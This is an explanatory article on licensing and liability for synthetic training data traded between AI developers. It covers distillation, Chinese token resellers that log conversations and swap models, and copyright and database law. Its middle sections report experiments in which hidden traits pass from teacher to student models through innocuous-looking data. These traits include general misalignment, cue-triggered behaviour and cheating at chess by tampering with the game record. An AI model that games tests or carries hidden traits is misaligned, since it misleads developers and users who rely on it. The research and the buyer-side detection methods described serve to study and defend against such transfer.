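# Licensing and liability for synthetic training data sold between AI developers

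## How generated data is made, traded and trained on

Synthetic training data is text, code or other material that one AI model generates and a developer uses to train another. Developers make this data themselves, buy or license it, download it from public sites, and resell it. A dataset can pass through several firms between the model that generated it and the users of the last model trained on it. Licensing determines what each firm may do with the data and what the seller promises about it, while liability determines who pays if the last model harms someone because of a problem that arose earlier in that chain. Experiments since 2025 have complicated both by showing that generated data can sometimes transfer a trait, such as a preference or a habit of cheating on tests, from one model to another even when nothing in the data mentions it.

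In a hypothetical case, vendor V pays developer A for access to A's model, uses it to generate 50,000 customer-service dialogues, and sells them to developer B for $200,000. B trains its own model on the dialogues, which makes A's model the teacher and B's the student. B then releases its model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters under a licence that may set conditions. Company C adapts B's model and offers it to the public. C has had no dealings with A or V and may not know that either exists.

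### Training and distillation

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the developer's software compares those probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a trained model with a smaller dataset, such as V's dialogues, to give it a particular skill or manner.

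Distillation is the training of a student model to imitate a teacher. How it works depends on what the student's developer can see. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student on them directly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down. In its most common form it is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{t} \sum_{i} q_{t,i} \log \frac{q_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}}$$

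x is a text from the training set, t runs over its token positions, and i runs over all the tokens that could appear at a position. The teacher's probability for token i at position t, given everything before that position, is q. The student's is p, which depends on the student's weights θ. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure developers mostly use for how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities are identical.

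Matching a teacher's probabilities gives the student more to learn from than a bare answer does. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) illustrates this with image labels. A human labels a photograph only "cat", but a teacher may assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The student can then also learn that this cat looks somewhat like a fox. Developers can soften the teacher's and student's probabilities with a temperature τ, a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At τ = 2, the four figures flatten to about 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives the unlikely options more weight. Most distillation methods for language models leave τ at 1, according to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026).

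A developer who distils from a proprietary model usually cannot see the teacher's probabilities. It sends requests through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another, and gets back text, which shows only the token the teacher wrote at each position. The teacher's distribution then becomes 1 on that token and 0 on every other, and the divergence reduces to the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the student's probability for the written token. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that distillation from text is supervised fine-tuning on what the teacher wrote.

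A student trained on sampled words still moves toward the teacher's distribution, but each example carries less information. In the cat example, a student that already matches the teacher has zero divergence, so training on the full probabilities changes nothing. If it trains instead on the single word "cat", its loss is −ln 0.72, about 0.33, and it can lower that loss only by giving "cat" a higher probability than the teacher does. Over many samples, "fox" and "dog" also appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and the pushes balance out because the average loss is lowest exactly where p equals q. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) makes the same observation about ordinary training, where each example has one correct token but a large body of examples teaches a distribution. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*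 (2026) describes the full probabilities as the richer signal.

This has two consequences for the trade. Because a dataset of dialogues is text, B uses ordinary fine-tuning, just as it would if people had typed all 50,000 dialogues. And B's model learns how the teacher chooses among words, as well as the facts about refunds and deliveries that a reader would find in the dialogues.

### Why developers want it

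A developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes as the main attraction (CNAS 2026). B, for example, needs conversations about late parcels, and V can have them written to order. Many developers also distil their own models to get cheaper ones. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions (CNAS 2026).

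Demand is large, if Anthropic's accusations are right. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts unauthorised distillation among seven areas of harm. In *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, the ZDNet Korea columnist 안 (2026) relays the report's largest figure, 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba alone. He adds that real conversations make better training material, because real users' questions tend to vary more than those a developer invents in bulk, and questions sent through coding tools come with real software projects attached.

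### The channels of trade

Commissioned data is the closest to ordinary contract work. B tells V what it needs and can specify the teacher, the prompts and the checks on the result. A fault in the data reaches only B's model. With a ready-made dataset, V picks the teacher before any buyer appears and sells the same file to several developers. A fault in that file reaches every buyer's model, and none of the buyers had a say in the choice of teacher.

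B could also skip the vendor and buy access to the teacher model directly from A. CNAS notes that some developers, including OpenAI, sell enterprise customers tools for this purpose. B would then have A's own statement of which model generated the data. B would also be bound by A's terms of service, including any ban on using the outputs to train a competing model.

The largest stock of data of doubtful origin that researchers have described is on Hugging Face, a free public hub where anyone can post models and datasets. Zilan Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found several datasets there of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6, with no clear source for the outputs. The security company SOCRadar reports that such datasets appear to come from resellers' logs and that developers have fine-tuned open-weight models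 on them. It considers an uploader suspicious if they have no institution, disclose no budget for API calls and don't explain where so much text came from. However, an uploader who had paid full price and kept no records would look the same. A developer who downloads the file is in the same practical position either way, because nobody guarantees the statement of who wrote it.

### Logs of other people's conversations

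Chinese developers call these resellers transfer stations (中转站). Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China. A transfer station is a server abroad that takes a customer's request, forwards it to the model through an account the operator controls, and returns the answer. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district who counted six such businesses among some 30 tenants. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., late November 2026) describes the market as still growing.

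Qian found that stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic, and she puts prices as low as 10% of the official price. A month later, Lenhard tracked 49 stations for *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) and found the cheapest selling at 97.8% below list price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, roughly $60.

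Traders explain the discount with a phrase from restaurant menus, "one fish, three meals". The first meal is reselling access that the operator got cheaply or by fraud. The second is secretly replacing the model the customer ordered with a cheaper one. The third is the record of the conversation. For every request, the operator's server logs the full prompt and response, the model's calls to other tools and each successive attempt. When the customer is programming, Qian writes, the log also contains long chains of reasoning, the context of a real software project and answers that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have said that reselling access is a way to win customers and that the real profit comes from collecting the logs.

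Whether operators regularly sell these logs, and to whom, is less certain than the retellings suggest. Qian calls such sales unverified when discussing them, but later writes that such data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a digest of her findings, cautions that they rest largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Low prices don't prove that operators sell logs either, because an operator whose accounts cost almost nothing can charge 3% of list price and still make money without selling them.

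Later statements agree with hers, though some are stronger evidence than others. On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about transfer stations. According to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), the ministry stated that some stations keep user data and sell it to model makers for training. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the same notice more cautiously, as a warning that badly protected data could leak or be sold. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer, told 中国新闻周刊 that people package complete conversations, especially from programming, for model makers. Her list of what the packages contain closely resembles the one Qian gave a month earlier, so she may not be an independent source. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum poster who describes specialised intermediaries and an industry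 worth billions of yuan, but these claims are impossible to check.

The most specific allegation is Anthropic's. According to 안, Anthropic accuses SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, in its September report of buying records of relay-service users' conversations with Claude from an outside data vendor and distilling from them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. 안 discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, which Anthropic also accuses in the report, but that tie would hardly lead him to overstate Anthropic's case. If the allegation is true, there is at least one documented buyer of such records, and it got them through a vendor, as B gets V's dialogues.

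Logs also differ from V's dialogues in who supplied the prompts, which matters for any later claim. V wrote or chose its own, while the prompts in a log come from a person who wanted help with a problem, may have pasted in an employer's code, and never agreed to supply training data.

### When the stated teacher is not the real one

Reselling access to a model makes the label on its output less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested this. It identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting how they provide it, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The researchers examined three of the services in depth, although Qian and 안 both write that they audited all 17. They requested eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families at each of the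 three, which makes 24 combinations of service and model.

Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on a fingerprint test, which puts a fixed set of questions to a model and measures how closely its answers resemble those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model on sale. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another sold GPT-4o-mini and returned answers close to those of Qwen2.5-7B, also an open-weight model. When the researchers tried the test on endpoints whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged an endpoint that was serving the model it claimed to serve 3% of the time. At that rate, false positives could account for only about one of the 11 mismatches.

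Six of the 11 mismatches point to a clearly weaker model, one to an earlier version of the same model, and four to a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The popular summary, that resellers pass off weak models as strong ones, therefore fits only some of the cases. In the result that journalists repeat most often, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical examination questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. This is weaker evidence of swapping than it looks, because the fingerprints at all three services matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so something other than a different model may have spoiled the answers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint supports an identification without proving it, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. They also did not test Claude, the model at the centre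 of Qian's account.

Any mismatch between the advertised model and the one that answered is a problem for a data buyer, even when the substitute is better, because the buyer needs to know which model's habits the text carries. Reading samples will not reveal a mismatch. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the substitute Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. A clear gap appeared only on competition mathematics, with 3.33% against 14.44%, and customer-service dialogues contain no such problems. Only the operator is sure to know which model answered, and 15 of the 17 services belong to individuals who do not disclose who they are.

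Suppose that V, to save money, buys its access from such a reseller instead of from A. V pays for A's model but receives 50,000 fluent dialogues written by a small open-weight model. V then tells B, in good faith but incorrectly, that A's model is the teacher. If C's customers later run into an odd trait that came from the dialogues, B won't find its origin by searching A's model.

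## Which traits generated data can carry into a model

If A's model is rude to customers, some of V's dialogues will contain rude replies, and B's model will learn to write them. B can read the dialogues and remove the rude ones, so this case needs no special rules. The argument for special rules rests on experiments in which a student model picks up a trait from text written by a teacher model, even though the text shows no sign of the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and they disagree about how easily it happens.

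### Owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their main experiment starts from a single model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They made one copy the teacher by adding "you love owls" to its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They asked the teacher to continue lists of arbitrary numbers and kept only the answers that consisted of numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on these answers without the owl prompt. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, report that the filter removed 23–38% of the answers and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

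After training, Cloud and colleagues asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Training on number lists from any teacher might change which animals a model picks, so the researchers also trained a student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt. They found the increase for several kinds of animals and trees.

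Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. A model fine-tuned on insecure code can become misaligned in general, giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. They used such a model as the teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the students still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is the closest to the trade, because anonymous uploaders post this kind of reasoning on Hugging Face.

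The filters might have missed hidden signs of the traits, so Cloud and colleagues looked for them by hand and with language models. Neither method found them reliably. Changing the student model gave better evidence that the filters had not missed a readable hint. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and a hint that any reader could understand should have worked on both students. Two different OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did pass traits to each other, and the researchers think OpenAI trained both from the same saved state.

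### Why the content of the text need not matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step in which the student imitates the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever input the two models are given.

A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and let the teacher have moved a short way from them, to θ₀ + Δ. For a given input, a matrix J records how much each of the model's raw output scores changes when each weight changes. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

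$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

The inner product of δ and Δ is positive when the student's step points at least partly in the teacher's direction:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its scores on that input. Training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared differences inserts another matrix between the two Js, but the result still cannot be negative. The argument does not depend on what the input is about.

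In a simplified example, a teacher and a student model each start with two weights at 0, and the teacher's weights then move to 0.1 and 0.1. Each model's score for a certain number is twice the first weight plus the second, so the teacher's score is 0.3 and the student's is 0. One training step toward the teacher's score, with a step size of 0.1, moves the student's weights to 0.06 and 0.03 and reduces their distance from the teacher's from 0.14 to 0.08. If the second weight also raises the score for "owl", the student's score for "owl" rises too, although it has trained only on a number.

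A student can, however, move toward the teacher overall while moving away from it on a particular trait. Suppose the owl score were 1.5 times the second weight minus the first. The teacher would score 0.05 and the student −0.015, so the student would have moved the wrong way on owls. The guarantee is firmer for whatever the teacher has just learned. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through the case where the teacher took a single training step on a task. In that case, the student's imitation step also leads toward better performance on the task.

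The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local result, which does not ensure that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the common start. The argument also fails if the two models start from different weights, because the student then has its own J and the expression is no longer a sum of squares, so it can be positive or negative.

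Sharing a starting point with the teacher makes a student much more likely to pick up its traits, which fits the failed transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen, but it isn't strictly required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of number-list experiments on Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their original training data, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points. A few runs in that group produced far larger increases, including one of 61.1 points, but the strongest cases often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language. Other researchers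 in 2026 reported transfer across model families through data that had passed inspection, although *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people and model judges could often find subtle traces in such data afterwards.

### How a prompt gets into the numbers

The theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher differs from the student only in having a system prompt. Their weights are the same, so Δ is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of this case.

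As a model processes text, it passes lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's activations, and used that shift as a steering vector. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the shift directly, students also acquired the preference. The students' own activations had moved in nearly the same direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the effect. A student seems to reproduce the teacher's shift because that is an easy way to predict the teacher's numbers.

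This account also helps explain why some traits transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, students picked up more of the preference when the steering vector worked better on the original Qwen2.5-7B, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering could not make the original model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer to students. Blank and colleagues do not consider the account complete, since the vectors reproduce only part of the effect in some settings.

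V's dialogues could transfer more than the ordinary character of A's model, because V also writes a system prompt. If the prompt tells A's model to be relentlessly cheerful, or to favour one courier company, B's model may pick up that tendency even if V later deletes every cheerful sentence and every mention of the courier.

### Ordinary sentences

Number lists don't represent customer-service dialogues well, so Gisler and colleagues tested prose. They prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love one animal and told it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates while preserving the meaning exactly. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, and a keyword filter removed words related to the animal. A third model rechecked a sample of the paraphrases that passed and rejected about 2% of them.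 The student model, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

The headline figure of 19 percentage points is the largest of five results. Student models whose teacher was prompted to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no prompt. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

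The researchers then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The dolphin teacher paraphrased the insults faithfully, yet its students still gained 18.1 points, and the eagle teacher's students gained 12.8. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. Gisler and colleagues had no human readers check the paraphrases, and they tested only one model. Even so, the experiment shows that a trait can pass to a student through the teacher's choice among equally accurate wordings, which ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to copy.

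### Skills and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complicated than a liking for dolphins could transfer, beginning with a skill. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is right only 27.3% of the time when counting how often a letter occurs in a string of unfamiliar words. The researchers trained a teacher model to do this well, had it answer 11,000 general instructions, filtered out anything about letters or spelling, and trained a student model on the text of the remaining answers. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When training was limited to part of each model's weights, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

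Letter counting is a problem for the steering-vector account. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues could construct for it reached 48.8%, and it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, where the better student still got 11.1% right. Evidently, a single vector can't capture some of what passes between models.

The result on cheating has the most obvious bearing on liability. The researchers used a chess test in which a model can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. They steered a teacher until it cheated in almost every game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for any group of control students. The three students cheated at similar rates (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%), though each rate comes from only 64 games.

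In the chess experiment, however, the student learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position and their probabilities, which a buyer of text does not get. In another experiment, on an arbitrary numerical function, the student learned part of the skill from the probabilities, but only the answer format from the text alone. The letter-counting result is therefore more relevant to B, because that student learned only from text. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but say they have not established how much it matters in commercial training. They failed to transfer letter counting to a model from another family, Nemotron-3-Nano, which scored 9.8% before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

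Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that traits can also pass through the scores a judge model gives a student model's own answers. A developer who buys only scores from another model, and no generated text, therefore still takes on some of this risk.

Traits can also survive several resales. Vo and colleagues built chains of ten models in which each generation trained only on number lists from the one before. The first teacher in each chain mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The researchers picked two of their three chains because the teachers produced many usable number lists, so the rate of decay may not be typical. Every generation also started as a fresh copy of the same base model, which is the most favourable condition for transfer.

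### The case that it is an artefact

Blank, Dubiński, Vo and their colleagues all trained their main student models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA itself produces the effect.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to them:

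$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose product is a correction with the same shape as W₀. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α scales the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead, or 0.4% as many. A low rank also limits how a student can change, because the correction can act in only r independent directions.

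Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and both were weaker at lower and higher ranks. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and did not appear in Meta's Llama 3.1. Their explanation is that a student could learn the teacher's numbers directly, but at some ranks LoRA leads it to a different solution in which numbers and animals are entangled.

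They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Before this training, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. The table gives the rates after training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
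|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student model trained with the Qwen prompt names wolves in half its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty prompt. Even 12.9% may overstate how much of the trait remains without the Qwen prompt, since the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scores almost the same under an empty prompt. Both students may be answering as the original model would without its default prompt.

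Nief and colleagues traced the dependence to particular words. When they applied the LoRA correction only while the student model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, most of the preference for cats and eagles returned. When they applied it everywhere except at that word, the preference almost vanished. The student model had apparently tied the trait to a word that appeared in every training example. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

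### Whether the results conflict

Nief and colleagues compared all ranks at a single learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, but low ranks need a higher rate. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U. When they then chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

Transfer under full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned one in 3%. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set did not make up for having less data. Students at higher ranks that made 40 passes over 10,000 lists acquired less of the preference than students that made two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that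 a loosely constrained student with little data can memorise its examples, while a tightly constrained student, or one with a great deal of data, has to find a general pattern that includes the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a small Pythia model.

The measurements are therefore compatible. Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples transfers nothing, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. But the claim that LoRA causes the effect does not hold. Even if it did, buyers would still have reason to worry, because companies commonly use LoRA in the fine-tuning services they sell.

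The finding about prompts has held up better. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt from their tenth-generation students, the rate of owl mentions dropped from 21.1% to zero. But the students' activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test question, so the trait remained in the model even though the test did not bring it out.

B cannot derive a threshold from these results. Its 50,000 dialogues fall between the 25,800 and 500,000 examples that Feng and colleagues tried, but those examples were number lists, and B would probably mix its dialogues with data from other sources. Feng and colleagues also report each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, whereas B would choose its rate to get good customer service, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The results do show that the same file can be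 harmless under one developer's training settings and harmful under another's, so V cannot know what its dialogues will do to a model it has never seen.

### What a buyer can find out

B can find obvious faults by reading the dialogues, such as false statements, rude replies and praise for a particular courier, but reading is much less useful against subliminal transfer. Gisler and colleagues compared the vocabulary of their dolphin-loving and neutral teachers and found, for example, that "wave" appeared five times in one set and once in the other. The word fit the sentence every time, so no reader would reject a file because of it.

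Statistical analysis can sometimes detect a trait that a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. The scrambled lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. When frequencies carry that much of the signal, someone could detect it by counting, but only if they had text from the same teacher without the trait for comparison, which V could produce and B usually could not.

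*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding a trait that nobody has named in advance. The tester takes several datasets on different tasks, all generated by one teacher model, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. The tester then looks for a change in the weights that is nearly identical in every copy, because the teacher's trait should be common to all the datasets, whereas the skills differ by task. Exaggerating that change makes the trait visible. For example, a model that has picked up a preference for an animal begins to mention it in answers on other subjects. The method always produces a candidate change, even when there is no trait to find, so the paper describes it as a screening procedure. A single file of dialogues is not enough for the method, but a vendor with a catalogue of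 datasets from one teacher could use it.

B might also try to clean the file by paraphrasing it, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students still often acquired the trait from paraphrased data. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly and made the student worse at the intended task. A modified training procedure reduced transfer and kept most of the task learning, although the results varied by model and trait.

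Knowing which teacher generated the data is more useful to B than reading the data carefully. B most needs to know whether the teacher and B's model descend from the same base model, since traits transfer far more strongly when they do. This makes secret substitutions by access resellers more serious. A reseller that charges for GPT-4o-mini but serves Qwen2.5-7B replaces a teacher whose base few developers outside OpenAI can use with one that anyone can download and build on. If B's model is also a Qwen2.5-7B, B has bought data from the teacher most likely to pass on its traits, while believing it came from a much safer one. B also needs to know what instructions V gave the teacher, because most of these experiments created the trait with only a system prompt. A warranty from V covering the teacher's base model and instructions would be more useful to B than a promise that the dialogues are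 clean.

Even an accurate name and prompt are not enough to predict how much of a trait will transfer. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on synthetic documents to give them a preference for bears. Moving the statements of that preference from the end of each document to the start left the teachers' preference about as strong but substantially weakened the preference their students acquired.

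Testing the trained model is the only way to measure the result directly, but tests can miss a trait in several ways. One-word questions can fail to reveal it. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still brought the teacher's animal into everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, and Nief and colleagues saw students of teachers that preferred wolves name wolverines. Some traits appear only on a cue, so a test that lacks the cue will not find them. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and students trained on those teachers' number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others.

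B's most informative test is to train a second copy of its model on answers to the same prompts from a different teacher. Any consistent difference between the two copies points to the first teacher and could serve as evidence of causation if someone later sues. This requires a second dataset and a second training run, and B must test both copies under every system prompt it expects its customers to use. C, however, downloads the open weights and writes a system prompt that B never sees. A trait that stayed hidden in B's tests could appear under C's prompt, so C has to run the tests again.

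## What a licence for generated data can grant and promise

V probably owns very little in the 50,000 dialogues it sells to B. In most countries a text that no human wrote has no copyright, and the other property rights fit generated data poorly. V can still restrict what B does with the file, and make promises about it, through a contract, which does not require a property right but binds only the parties who agreed to it.

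### Copyright in text that nobody wrote

American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refused to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's AI system had made on its own, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The rule remains in place, but the Supreme Court has not settled it for future cases.

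People who use AI as a tool can still own some copyright in the result. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) notes that the US Copyright Office accepts copyright in a sufficiently creative arrangement of generated material. If an editor at V chose and ordered the dialogues with some creativity, V might own the copyright in that selection. Using a script to discard badly formatted answers would not be creative enough. As Dow Jones Risk Journal's *Synthetic Data in AI Model Training* (2026) points out, copyright in a selection does not extend to the individual records, so a rival could freely copy single dialogues.

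EU law reaches a similar result because it protects only an author's own intellectual creation. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament insisted that fully generated content should remain ineligible for copyright, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

The UK is the exception, at least by statute. A 1988 act gives 50 years of protection to a work with no human author and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. With a general-purpose model, that is usually the person who typed the prompt, so V may own the dialogues in the UK. However, the act also requires originality, which courts now define by human creative choices, and no court has worked out how machine-written text could pass that test. The UK government found little evidence that anyone relies on the protection and proposes to remove it. OpenAI told the government that it does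 not claim copyright in its models' outputs. If A takes the same view, A's control over the dialogues comes from contract too.

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against protecting generated output. One protected an image because the user had determined some of its details through prompts. More recently, the Beijing Internet Court has required claimants to prove their creative effort with the original prompts and a record of how they selected and changed the output, the National Law Review reports. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Shanghai court went further in November 2025 and treated list-like prompts as mere ideas. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 but left this question open because opinion was too divided, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. V's chances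 look poor under the stricter rulings, because a template that a script fills with thousands of combinations of product, complaint and mood is closer to a list than to a composition.

### The database right and trade secrecy

The EU also gives the maker of a database a separate right, which requires no creativity but does require substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Money spent on creating the contents does not count, as Fieldfisher's *Defending in numbers* explains. This rule comes from *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, which the EU's highest court decided in 2004. A presentation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, applies the rule to AI and treats it as a major obstacle for generated databases. What V paid for access to A's model is a cost of creation, so it does not count. A European company that gathers generated dialogues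 from public sites may therefore have a better claim to the right than the company that had a model generate them.

Trade secret law can impose liability on people who never signed an agreement. American and EU law both protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who acquires such information can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that another person leaked it. V can sell the file to several buyers and keep this protection if each buyer accepts a duty of confidence, but V loses the protection once the file becomes generally available.

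An English dispute over horse-racing data shows the appeal and the limits of relying on secrecy to protect data. The High Court found no copyright in betting odds that an algorithm had produced by "routine work", and Freshfields' *Protecting data sets still something of a gamble* concluded that the law of confidence can fill such gaps. In 2020, however, the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's finding on confidence by a majority.

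### What happens when the file leaks

Suppose V's contract forbids resale and an employee of B posts the dialogues on Hugging Face, where developer D finds them. V can sue B for breach of contract. V has no contract with D and probably has no claim against it unless D had reason to suspect a leak.

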